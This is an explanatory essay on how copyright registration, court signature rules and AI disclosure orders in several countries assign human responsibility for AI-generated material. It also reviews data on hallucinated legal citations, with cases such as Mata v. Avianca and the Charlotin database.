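Copyright applicants have a duty to disclose AI-generated material, which the US patent system does not require. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), the transcript of a public webinar, goes through an invented example called *Rainbow Valley*, in which Caitlyn has written a children's book and used AI to make the pictures.

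Caitlyn names herself as the author and ticks a box to show that she created the text. On another screen, she excludes the artwork, either by ticking a box or by typing something like "artwork generated by AI". Next to this, she enters the text as the new material she is registering. She then submits the complete book, including the pictures, which her registration will not cover.

The examiner sees the form and the book, and can write to Caitlyn if something is unclear. Examiners do not routinely ask for drafts, sketches or prompts. The Office tells applicants that a brief general statement is enough and that they will never have to list every use of AI. If Caitlyn had drawn some of the pictures herself, she could exclude "some AI generated artwork" without saying which.

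Applicants do not have to disclose small contributions from AI. The test is whether the AI's part would qualify for copyright if a human had made it. A forest in the background of a picture would qualify, but corrected spelling or a blurred number plate would not. Novelists can also use AI to suggest plot points without disclosing it, as long as they write the text themselves.

If AI had also written Caitlyn's text and she had still ticked the box, nothing on the form would have revealed it. Much the same happened with the pictures in *Zarya of the Dawn*. The first application named a human author and did not mention AI, and the Office accepted it "at face value". The Office asked questions only after the applicant announced on social media that they had registered AI artwork. It then cancelled the registration and issued the narrower one.

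Leaving out essential information can lead to cancellation of the registration, and it can also undermine the owner's lawsuit against someone for copying. Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, a court may disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused the application had it known the truth. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the applicant must have been aware of the inaccuracy or wilfully blind to it.

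The second condition could help someone who hid the AI pictures in a book like Caitlyn's, because the text might have qualified for registration on its own. Robert Kasunic, the official in charge of registration policy, said in the webinar that even if a registration survives, the owner cannot sue over undisclosed AI material. A false claim can therefore hurt the owner's case in court, but only if someone investigates. As with patents, the person most likely to investigate is someone the owner has sued.

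### Two other approaches

In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court held that the user who made a disputed picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion was its author. He had chosen more than 150 prompts and then made further adjustments, which the court said reflected his own "intellectual achievements". The decision does not bind other Chinese courts. Japanese guidelines from 2024 similarly tell people to consider the content of the prompts, the number of attempts, how the user chose among the results, and any later changes.

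Under these tests, creators have a reason to keep their prompts and intermediate versions, somewhat as California police must keep the AI's first draft. The records would show how a user shaped a picture. For a factual text, they might also show whether anyone corrected it, though a court deciding on copyright would have no particular reason to look for corrections.

British law has protected some works that have no human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" counts as the author of a computer-generated work, and protection lasts for 50 years. The government consulted on this rule in 2021 and decided to keep it, partly because no court had applied it to AI. In December 2024 it opened another consultation that included computer-generated works.

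Section 9(3) is close to what Thaler wanted in the United States. It attaches a person to the work without requiring them to create, understand or read any of it. It has the advantage that people who want protection have less reason to pretend they wrote something themselves.

India briefly went further when its Copyright Office registered *Suryast* in 2020 with both Sahni and RAGHAV as authors. The office issued a notice withdrawing the registration a year later. CIPPIC reports that Sahni has applied to register the work in several countries, in what he calls "legal test cases".

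### Creative work and careful work

Copyright rewards creative choices, which may have little to do with whether a text is correct. Suppose an AI system writes a guide to edible mushrooms, and an editor decides which species to include and how to arrange them. Those choices could earn her a copyright in the arrangement. She then changes one word to correct an entry that calls a poisonous species edible. The correction is probably the most useful thing she does, but it adds nothing to her claim, because copyright does not protect short phrases. Rewriting every entry in a livelier style could add more to her claim, even if she left the mistake in.

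The rule may still lead to some accidental checking. An editor who selects and arranges entries will usually look at them, and might spot an obvious error. But she does not have to know anything about mushrooms, and nobody asks her to confirm that the guide is safe.

In one of the webinar's examples, Yuki Hiroshi writes a memoir in Japanese and uses AI to translate it into English, which she does not speak. The Copyright Office would probably refuse to register the translation. It advises her to register the Japanese original, because anyone who copies the English version will also infringe the original. This is sensible advice about copying, and the application does not have to mention AI. But Hiroshi cannot check the translation her English readers will buy, and copyright law gives neither her nor her publisher a reason to find someone who can.

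Some works are valuable without copyright. Suppose an AI company publishes a five-page proof that settles a famous mathematical problem and names its model as the only author. Copyright covers the wording of a proof but not the mathematics, so even a human author could not stop others from using the result. By naming the model, the company would give up at most the exclusive right to five pages of text. It would still have good reasons to check the proof, as Anthropic did with its 3-SAT algorithm, but copyright would not be one of them.

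### Jobs and exaggerated claims

Supporters of the human-authorship rule mostly defend it as a protection for people who make a living from creative work. If a company can own copyright only in what humans create, it has a reason to keep paying them. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, told the Copyright Office that rewarding AI content could "obliterate the markets for much human creation". The Authors Guild feared for the "creative middle class". The Office shared their concern about a flood of AI material and recommended against any new protection for it.

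That reason is real but fairly weak, because a small human contribution can secure a lot of protection. A publisher that replaces its illustrator with Midjourney but keeps the writer can still sue anyone who copies the text or the layout. A film with AI-generated special effects is copyrightable as a whole, even though the effects on their own are not. The rule also doesn't stop companies from selling unprotected material. Hugging Face, an AI company, told the Office that the hope of owning a model's output drives "very little to no innovation" in generative AI. If so, refusing copyright is unlikely to slow the technology much.

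The rule also gives applicants a reason to exaggerate their contribution. Someone whose novel is mostly machine-written gets more protection by claiming the whole text than by disclaiming most of it. It is unclear how often this happens. By June 2023 the Office had received fewer than 100 claims that it knew included AI-generated content, though it receives about 500,000 applications in total each year. Either few people were trying to register such works, or many were not mentioning the AI.

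The U.S. Copyright Office has found that some applicants left AI off the form but named the tool in the title or acknowledgements. They were probably careless rather than deceptive, since anyone hiding the AI would have removed its name from the book too. Sahni listed the AI tool RAGHAV as his co-author, explained what it had done, and is now suing over the Office's refusal to register the work.

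## Court filings: what the signature certifies

The rules for court filings require a human signature but not a human author, so a court can accept a machine-written brief as long as a person takes responsibility for it. Stephen Thaler's patent and copyright claims failed because they named a machine as the inventor or author.

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* requires at least one lawyer on the case to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper in his or her own name. People without a lawyer sign for themselves. The clerk accepts an unsigned paper, but the judge must strike it unless the lawyer or party signs it promptly after learning of the omission.

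### What the signer certifies

People who sign or file a paper, or who later rely on it in argument, certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that, as far as they know:

- the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay,
- its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a non-frivolous case for changing it,
- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or the paper identifies them as likely to have it after more investigation, and
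- its denials of the other side's claims have a reasonable basis.

Rule 11 applies regardless of who or what wrote the paper. It already covers the most familiar errors of language models, because an invented court decision cannot support a legal argument and an invented quotation cannot support a factual claim.

Unlike the inventor's oath, a Rule 11 signature certifies that the signer has done some checking. How much depends on the circumstances. The advisory committee on the federal rules explained in 1983 that a court might consider how much time the signer had, whether they had to rely on the client for the facts, and whether they depended on another lawyer. Someone with a day to prepare can reasonably file a less thoroughly researched argument than someone with a month. It is harder to think of circumstances that excuse citing a case without looking it up, since the check takes a few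 minutes.

The opposing party often verifies the certification, though Rule 11 doesn't assign anyone to do so, because an error in the filing may help that party win.

### A duty that the signer cannot delegate

The signature requirement seems to have had little effect in its first few decades. Under the original rule of 1937, lawyers certified that there was "good ground to support" a pleading, and good faith was enough. By 1983 the committee had concluded that the rule did not deter abuse and that judges were reluctant to punish anyone, so it required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry and made sanctions mandatory. The committee was worried about baseless claims and delaying tactics, but two Supreme Court decisions on the 1983 version also apply rather well to AI drafts.

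In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the lawyer Ray LeFlore had signed court papers accusing the defendants of forging his client's signature. The trial judge found that the claim had no basis and that counsel had not investigated it properly. He imposed a $100,000 sanction on LeFlore's firm and later moved half of it to LeFlore himself. The US Supreme Court held that the rule on signing court papers allowed sanctions only against the lawyer who signed, not the firm. Justice Scalia reasoned that the signer cannot leave the checking to a partner or "some trusted subordinate", because a signature represents that "he personally has applied his own judgment". By the same reasoning, a lawyer presumably can't delegate that judgment to a chatbot.

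In *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), the US Supreme Court dealt with a signer who was sincere but wrong. Business Guides published trade directories and planted small errors in them, called seeds, to catch anyone who copied. In 1986 it accused Chromatic, a one-man company operating out of a garage, of copying ten seeds, and asked for an urgent court order. The judge's law clerk asked what was false in each of the ten listings, and Business Guides then withdrew three of them. This made the clerk suspicious. The clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses and found that nine of the ten listings contained no errors.

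An employee had compiled the list of seeds by comparing the printed directory with the questionnaires that businesses had filled in. Wherever the two differed, she assumed the directory was wrong, but the questionnaires contained mistakes that proofreaders had corrected. The magistrate accepted this explanation, but the company still lost and had to pay $13,865.66. The Supreme Court agreed that good faith was no defence, because Rule 11 requires signers to do what a reasonable person would have done before signing.

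Like an unchecked AI draft, the company's list was specific and plausible, but nobody had checked it against the facts. The trial court did not blame the law firm for trusting its client at first, because the matter seemed urgent, but faulted it for not checking the other seven listings once three had turned out to be wrong. By the same reasoning, a lawyer who finds one invented case in a draft and deletes it without checking the other citations has not made a reasonable inquiry.

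### The 1993 amendments

The committee rewrote Rule 11 again in 1993, partly to reduce the number of motions for sanctions. Under the 1983 version, lawyers sometimes kept a weak claim because dropping it could look like an admission that they should never have made it. The amended rule gives them a safe harbour. An opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the motion on the other side, and cannot file it if the signer withdraws or corrects the offending passage within 21 days.

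The safe harbour works well for removing errors from a case, including invented citations, but less well for making people check before they file, since a lawyer who risks filing an unread draft can withdraw it if the other side notices. A judge may order the signer to explain a filing even when the opponent has made no motion. The safe harbour does not apply then, although the judge should take a prompt correction into account. The committee expected judges to issue such orders mainly in situations close to contempt of court.

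The amendments also made sanctions optional again. Judges must limit them to what will deter repetition, and fines normally go to the court rather than the opponent, though courts have other powers to award expenses. An opponent who spends a day exposing invented cases may therefore receive no compensation.

The committee reversed *Pavelic* on law firms, so a firm now shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Justice Marshall had argued for this in his dissent, reasoning that the threat of sanctions would lead a firm to monitor its lawyers without making them less careful. The signer's own duty remains, and the committee still calls it nondelegable.

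The 1983 rule stated that a signature certified that the signer had read the paper. In 1993 the committee removed those words as unnecessary, because nobody could meet the other obligations without reading it. That was a safe assumption at the time, since lawyers had to write the text or find it somewhere, but the deletion looks odd in hindsight.

### Disclosing the use of AI

Some American judges thought Rule 11 was not enough on its own. In May 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, began requiring a separate certificate from every lawyer in his cases. Above the Law (2023), a legal news site, reported that he would strike the filings of anyone who failed to provide it. In the *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, lawyers promise either that generative AI will draft no part of any filing or that a human will check whatever it drafts against printed law reports or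 traditional databases. The promise covers filings the lawyer has yet to write, so it works more as a warning at the start of a case than as a statement about any particular document.

Starr's court later adopted a rule for all its judges. Since September 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024) has required parties to disclose on the first page of a brief that it was prepared with generative AI. The judge can ask which parts the AI produced. A party that files a brief without the disclosure certifies that AI prepared none of it. The rule does not require the party to say whether anyone checked the AI's work, a matter left to Rule 11.

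Other orders require signers to disclose AI use and certify that someone checked the work. A *Standing Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia covers the use of AI "in any capacity". Signers must name the tool and certify under penalty of perjury that they have independently reviewed the document. The Denton County District Courts in Texas require a certificate that a human verified AI-generated material against sources that do not use AI. In Pennsylvania, Magistrate Judge José Arteaga requires signers to identify the AI-generated passages, explain how they used the tool, and certify that they verified every citation to the law or the record.

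Disclosure plausibly has two benefits. The judge and the opponent learn which filings deserve a closer look, and just before filing, lawyers have to think about how they used the software. The second benefit resembles the caution that Lon Fuller attributed to formalities. Courts also had a practical reason to act. The law firm Snell & Wilmer reports in *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* that the court proposed the amendment after seeing more and more filings whose authors had not verified the AI's output.

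*Wilson v. KIPP Texas, Inc.* (2025), from the Northern District of Texas, shows how the disclosure rule can fail. Joy Wilson was suing her former employer, and her lawyer asked ChatGPT to compare the descriptions of her old job and a newer one. He put the results into her sworn declaration as word-for-word quotations, eleven of which did not exist. His brief relied on the declaration and did not disclose the use of AI, so he falsely certified that he had used none.

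The employer discovered the problem by reading its own job description. Judge Kinkeade found breaches of both the disclosure rule and Rule 11. He ordered the lawyer to pay for the employer's reply and take two hours of classes on AI, and he allowed Wilson to file a corrected version.

The disclosure rule gave the judge a second reason to punish the lawyer, but it had neither made the lawyer check nor alerted anyone. This is only one case, and it is one where the rule failed. If the first-page heading prompts other lawyers to reread their drafts, those successes won't appear in court opinions.

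The main objection to disclosure is that its proper scope is becoming hard to define. The Texas definition includes any tool that learns from a large database of examples and can generate new content from a prompt. As word processors and legal databases acquire such features, an honest lawyer may have to put the heading on almost every brief, and the judge will then learn very little from it. The rule also has gaps. A federal judge in Dallas held that it applies only to briefs, so a man who represented himself could not have broken it even if AI had written his complaint, as Law360 reported in *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024).

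### Florida's attestation about authorities

Florida, by contrast, has barred its courts since 15 June 2026 from requiring signers to disclose AI use or make separate certifications about it, though courts can still warn people about the dangers. The Supreme Court of Florida, in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), called the local disclosure orders reasonable but objected to the "patchwork" they had created.

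In their place, the court added a line to the statewide signature rule, Rule 2.515. Signers already represented that they had read the document, that there were good grounds to support it, and that they were not filing it to cause delay. They now also represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies to lawyers and people representing themselves, whether or not they used AI. Possible sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The amended paragraph has no safe harbour like the federal one, but the signer gets notice and a chance to respond.

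The new line is much easier to enforce than a duty of reasonable inquiry, because a judge can look up whether a case exists but would have to find out what the lawyer did to decide whether an inquiry was reasonable. Florida's rule also doesn't have to define AI, and it covers citations that a human made up or copied wrongly. Signers vouch for the good grounds only to the best of their knowledge and belief, but the line about authorities has no such qualification. A careful lawyer who gets a citation wrong has therefore breached it on a literal reading, though the judge need not impose a sanction.

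The new line's weakness is its narrow scope. A case can exist and be correctly cited without helping the argument. Perhaps "accurately cited" includes describing what the court decided, but the rule doesn't define the phrase. A lawyer could also use another program to confirm that every case exists, without reading any of them. The new line would not have caught the false quotations in *Wilson*, because they were attributed to a job description, which is not a legal authority. The older, vaguer promise of good grounds still has to cover errors of that kind.

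The Supreme Court of Florida made the change on its own initiative, without first publishing it for comment. It invited comments until 11 August 2026, eight weeks after the rule took effect.

### England's named lawyer

England and Wales may require even less beyond the signature on a legal argument. The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, set up a working group on AI under the senior judge Sir Colin Birss. Its interim report of February 2026, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, proposed that lawyers need not declare any use of AI in statements of case, which set out a claim or defence, or in skeleton arguments, which summarise the legal points. The document would only have to name the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it.

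The working group kept this position in its final report, published at the end of October. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, it also rejected a general duty to name the AI tools used. The group does want a new practice direction (instructions that accompany the court rules) to bring together lawyers' existing duties to verify their work and the sanctions for misusing AI.

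A name on a court filing is useful because it identifies someone who could lose their licence to practise. English barristers and solicitors must not mislead the court, and judges can make them pay costs, refer them to their regulator or, in serious cases, start contempt proceedings. The Civil Justice Council feared that a declaration about AI would lead to more questions for the court and more delay. It also saw a risk that making lawyers identify the tool would seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software.

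However, lawyers already had all these duties before the working group met, and invented citations still reached the High Court, as in *Ayinde* (2025). The name on a skeleton argument is also a weaker attestation than a Rule 11 signature, because it identifies the person responsible but does not expressly certify that they made any inquiry. For some witness statements, the interim report raised the question of whether a firm's name would be enough. The US Supreme Court had settled that question for American lawyers in *Pavelic* (1989), when it held the individual signer responsible rather than the firm.

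The English approach also doesn't work for people who represent themselves, because they have no professional regulator. Many will use a chatbot because they can't afford anything else. The working group's terms of reference excluded them, but in its final report the group asked the Council to urgently consider guidance for them.

### Why evidence is different from argument

A judge who doubts a legal argument can read the cases. If the argument is sound, it makes little difference who wrote it. Evidence from a witness depends on its origin, because the court wants to know what that person saw or remembers, and nobody can look that up. Suppose a witness says, "I think the van was blue", and a program edits this to "The van was blue". The new sentence may be true, and the witness may happily sign it, but it hides a doubt that the other side could have asked about.

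English rules require a witness statement to be in the witness's own words where practicable. A solicitor may write the words down, and a program may transcribe them. The interim report raised concerns about AI "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the witness's words. Consultation respondents had similar worries, which resemble the fear that a police officer might come to remember events as an AI-drafted report describes them.

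The final report recommends that witnesses of fact, who testify about events and not as experts, declare that no AI tool has "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (Legal Futures, 2026) quotes the working group's explanation that it cares about the result of using AI, not the use itself. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) adds that witnesses could still use any particular tool. In effect, the declaration adds a kind of authorship rule to the witness's signature.

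Lawyers have objected to the word "influenced". Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports their concern that even routine preparation and research might count as influence. A witness who asks a chatbot when a meeting took place, and then remembers it better, has arguably let AI influence the evidence. A lawyer quoted by the firm Pinsent Masons called for precise wording because people could face sanctions over declarations they make to a court.

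The declaration may also come from the wrong person. Solicitors usually prepare witness statements, and the interim report would have required the lawyer to declare that AI had not generated the content of a trial statement. The final report requires the witness to declare it instead. The witness can say whether the statement matches what they remember, but may not know what the solicitor's software did to the draft. In Texas, Wilson swore to her declaration, but the judge held her lawyer solely responsible for what ChatGPT had put in it.

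Records would help here, as they do with California's police reports. The interim report noted that statements prepared with AI could mislead the court unless someone has to keep notes or a recording of the interview.

Expert witnesses get more freedom because other people can test their reasoning. An engineer who uses AI to analyse data may put the results in a report, but the working group wants a declaration with enough detail for the court and the other side to examine the results. In a survey that the interim report cites, 20% of responding experts had used AI in this role. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported in November that one judge, without waiting for the rules to change, had given an instruction that followed the line of the Council's recommendation.

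New South Wales is stricter about both evidence and argument. According to the Civil Justice Council's summary of the state Supreme Court's practice note SC Gen 23, every affidavit or witness statement must state that AI was not used to generate its content. A party may ask for permission to use AI on an annex or exhibit, but only in exceptional cases and with detailed information about the planned use. Authors who use AI for written submissions must verify in the document itself that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant to the case. The relevance requirement partly closes the gap in Florida's rule, since an author can hardly judge relevance without reading the decision.

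A statement that AI generated nothing is easier for a witness to understand than one about AI's influence, and if it is false, a court can punish the witness with less argument about what it meant. But requiring it disadvantages witnesses who would benefit from AI's help. Someone who writes English badly might use AI to turn honest but confused notes into clear sentences, then read the result carefully and correct it. In New South Wales, that person could not truthfully make the required statement, even if every sentence was right.

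## Court filings: what false citations reveal about signers

The signer of a US court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry, but a judge reading the filing usually can't tell whether they did. Hallucinated citations, which are AI-generated references to sources that do not exist or do not say what is claimed, sometimes show that the signer didn't make one. Anyone can find out in a few minutes that a source doesn't exist, so when a made-up case reaches the court, it is fairly safe to conclude that the signer never looked it up.

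A brief that cites only real cases may still come from a careless lawyer whose software happened to make no mistakes. Occasionally, a false citation doesn't reflect carelessness, because the error came from a source that lawyers normally trust. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that did not exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a public database of such incidents, records that the court attributed the error to reliance on Bloomberg Law and refused to impose sanctions.

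### *Mata v. Avianca*

The best-known example comes from a federal court in New York in 2023, where two lawyers from the same firm worked on Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Steven Schwartz researched and drafted the papers with ChatGPT, which made up several judicial opinions. Peter LoDuca signed and filed the papers. According to a summary by Midpage, a legal research site, LoDuca did not meaningfully verify the cases, although he signed one of the documents under penalty of perjury.

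Avianca's lawyers pointed out on 15 March that they could not find several of the cases, and the judge raised the same problem in April. LoDuca responded with a signed affidavit that attached excerpts from the fake opinions, so his second signature was no more reliable than his first, even though he gave it after a specific warning. The lawyers on LoDuca's side admitted what ChatGPT had done only after the judge ordered them to explain why he should not punish them.

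In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, but that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role". He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. Above the Law reported that they had to pay $5,000 and write to the real judges named on the fake opinions they had cited, but that Castel did not refer them for professional discipline.

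Mata had two lawyers, and LoDuca was supposed to check Schwartz's work. Under *Pavelic*, a signer could not leave that checking to a colleague. But LoDuca relied on Schwartz, who relied on ChatGPT, and opposing counsel were the first to look for the cases.

### Charlotin's database

Charlotin started his database in April 2025, when he noticed how little data there was on hallucinations in court. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). An entry usually means that a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. He counts decisions rather than punishments, and many entries record only a warning.

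Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database file in October 2026. The file then held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States. US entries involving lawyers had risen from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that point.

More recently, the worldwide number of cases has started to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Part of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. His database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, and if no more than 117 of those date from the fourth quarter, at least 33 are older decisions that he found late. But the third quarter would need another 86 cases to match the first, so the decline is probably real.

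### Lawyers and people without one

People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries in Vaquill's count, and lawyers for 587. The split is more uneven in a separate British collection kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, which reached 100 entries in October. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64% of them to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. He warns that his collection includes suspected and disputed errors and does not show which group makes mistakes more often.

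A made-up case in a filing shows that the signer didn't check it, but the likely reason depends on whether the signer is a lawyer. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* that people without lawyers have no access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. These litigants lack the information and competence that substantive review requires. Lawyers have both, or could easily get them, so a lawyer who files a made-up case was probably short of time or saw no reason to check. Lawyers' filings are therefore the better test of whether a signature rule makes capable people check.

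*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Riana Pfefferkorn, is the most detailed study of those lawyers. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published it. Pfefferkorn downloaded Charlotin's US entries on 9 October 2025 and excluded 160 cases involving people without lawyers, which left 114 in which the court or the opposing lawyers had suspected or shown that AI caused errors in a lawyer's filing. She read the court orders to identify who was responsible, then looked up each firm's size. She sometimes had to guess whether a lawyer worked alone.

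Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Two had more than a thousand lawyers. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of these, Westlaw's tools in six and Anthropic's Claude in five.

Small and solo practices would supply many of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careful, since they dominate the American profession, by Pfefferkorn's account. Judging whether their lawyers are less careful would require the number of AI-assisted filings from firms of each size. Still, her explanation for why so many cases come from small practices is plausible. A lawyer working alone has nobody to take over some of the checking when the caseload gets too heavy or a child is ill, and AI is most attractive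 to the people with the least time to check it.

### What the counts leave out

The number of recorded cases depends on four quantities, which can be multiplied together:

recorded cases = *N* × *h* × *u* × *d*

- *N* is the number of filings that people draft with AI.
- *h* is the share of those drafts that contain a made-up case.
- *u* is the share of the faulty drafts that signers file without catching the error.
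- *d* is the share of the faulty filings that a court notices and discusses in a decision that Charlotin finds.

Only *u* measures how well signers review their drafts, and the database gives only the product of all four.

US entries involving lawyers rose about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. If lawyers used AI for five times as many filings and courts became three times as likely to catch and discuss the errors, that would account for the whole increase without signers becoming more careless. If AI use only doubled and nothing else changed except the signers' care, the share of faulty drafts they missed would have had to rise more than sevenfold. That is possible only if they caught at least 86% of faulty drafts in 2024, which seems too high, so wider use of AI and better detection probably explain a good part of the increase.

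There is some evidence about *N* for people without lawyers. *The New Pro Se* (2026) finds, from about 2.8 million federal civil filings, that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% afterwards. In the types of case with an especially large increase, the study compared the style of recent complaints with that of complaints from before generative AI, and estimated that AI had helped write 13.9% of the recent ones that did not use a standard form. These complaints also contained more citations, and so more opportunities for error. The study does not cover lawyers.

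Liu and colleagues measured something close to *h* by giving 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT released between late 2023 and late 2025 and looking up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fake. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At 6.57%, a brief with ten citations would contain at least one fake about half the time (1 − 0.9343^10 ≈ 0.49) if the errors were independent. They probably cluster in certain briefs, so the true figure may be lower.

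Models have improved a good deal since GPT-5.1, and Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools are the main reason for the recent decline in cases. If so, we can learn little about signers from the decline. A lawyer who never reads a draft won't appear in the database if the model made no mistakes, so the number of recorded cases will approach zero as *h* does, even if nobody checks anything. Made-up cases were an unusually good test of review in 2025, but they are becoming a weaker one.

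The hardest term to estimate is *d*. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported that the database grew from 149 cases to 690 in about six months. It argued that better detection was unlikely to explain the growth, because better detection should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But the database covers only errors that a court discussed. If a judge missed a fake citation in 2023 and decided the case, hardly anyone has a reason to go back and look, so the shortage of old cases is weak evidence that fake citations were rare then.

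False citations are easier to count in scientific papers than in court filings, because researchers can check every reference instead of waiting for someone to complain. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of such errors, even though every paper has named authors. Courts probably catch a larger share, since an opponent gains from finding a fake, but this safeguard weakens when the opponent also relies on AI. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a judge had removed lawyers on both sides because both had used AI.

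Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. They are clearly few compared with all litigation, but the relevant comparison is with filings drafted by AI, and the total would have to include undetected errors. The best way to find out how common false citations are would be to take a random sample of court filings and look up every citation, as Yin did.

### Explanations that individual cases rule out

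Small firms' lack of policies or support does not entirely explain false citations. On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known firms, filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case. The motion contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, as the Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. A single case like this can't measure how often signers check their filings.

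Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, said in his letter of apology that the firm had comprehensive policies and training requirements, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* adds that the firm's standard review also missed the errors. Several layers of review can therefore fail at once, perhaps more easily when a motion is urgent. Policies may still help, and may be one reason very large firms appear rarely in Pfefferkorn's sample.

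Ignorance of the risk does not fully explain false citations either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had a written AI policy and had trained over 200 of its staff. When the lawyer learned that his brief contained made-up quotations, he removed the quotation marks but did not correct what the brief said about the cases. The court made him pay $2,500 himself.

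Lawyers who switch from ChatGPT to a specialist product can still get hallucinated results. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the lawyer had used CoCounsel, which is sold by the publisher of Westlaw.

Some signers may not realise that they are using AI. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, November 2026) quoted a Guardian report about a senior English prosecutor who had cited a made-up case in the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an ordinary internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". Looking up the case would have prevented the error, but a policy on approved AI tools probably would not.

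The source of a false citation can also remain unknown. In the English case *Ayinde*, a claim against the London Borough of Haringey, the claimant's legal team cited five authorities that did not exist. Regan (2025), in *The insider*, noted that people blamed AI but that there was no accepted explanation. The court held a further hearing in May 2025 on whether to begin contempt proceedings, according to Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review* (2025). The court could see that nobody had checked the five authorities properly without settling where they had come from.

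### Experts and judges

Expert witnesses, like lawyers, have put their names to AI errors in court. Charlotin has a separate category for them, which Pfefferkorn left out of her study, and she mentions *Concord v. Anthropic* as a prominent case excluded for this reason. An expert's error is in one way more troubling than a lawyer's, because the court relies on the expert for knowledge it doesn't have. A judge can look up a precedent, but may struggle to tell whether a technical article supports the expert's opinion.

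Judges have also signed orders that rest on fake citations. A Georgia appeals court vacated one such order, which appeared to be the first known ruling in favour of someone who had relied on cases invented by AI, according to Belanger (2025) in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*. Neither the person who filed the false citations nor the judge had caught them.

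A judge's signature on an order has far greater legal effect than a lawyer's signature on a brief, but fewer people can challenge it. Rule 11 does not apply to court orders, so the losing party has to appeal, which takes money and time. Some people who lose because of a made-up case will give up before anyone finds it. The record of judges' errors is therefore likely to be especially incomplete.

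### Errors in real cases

A made-up case is the easiest kind of hallucination to catch. A lawyer can also cite a real case but misstate its contents. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) counts 933 such matters among the 2,203 in a public tracker, or 42%. To find these errors, the signer has to read the decision, not just look up its name.

Language models are prone to this mistake. Demir gave several models passages from real court opinions and asked them to choose what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of the questions, he replaced the right answer with a similar one from another case and offered "none of these" as an option. Six generative language models picked a wrong answer between 38% and 86% of the time. Most were cheap models on low reasoning settings. Stronger models may do better, but a busy lawyer may well use a cheap one.

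Software can help check citations. Liu and colleagues built a system that used GPT-5 to search legal databases, and it found 84.4% of the errors they had planted in real briefs. But it had trouble with wrong page numbers and flagged many correct citations, so a human still had to sort through the results.

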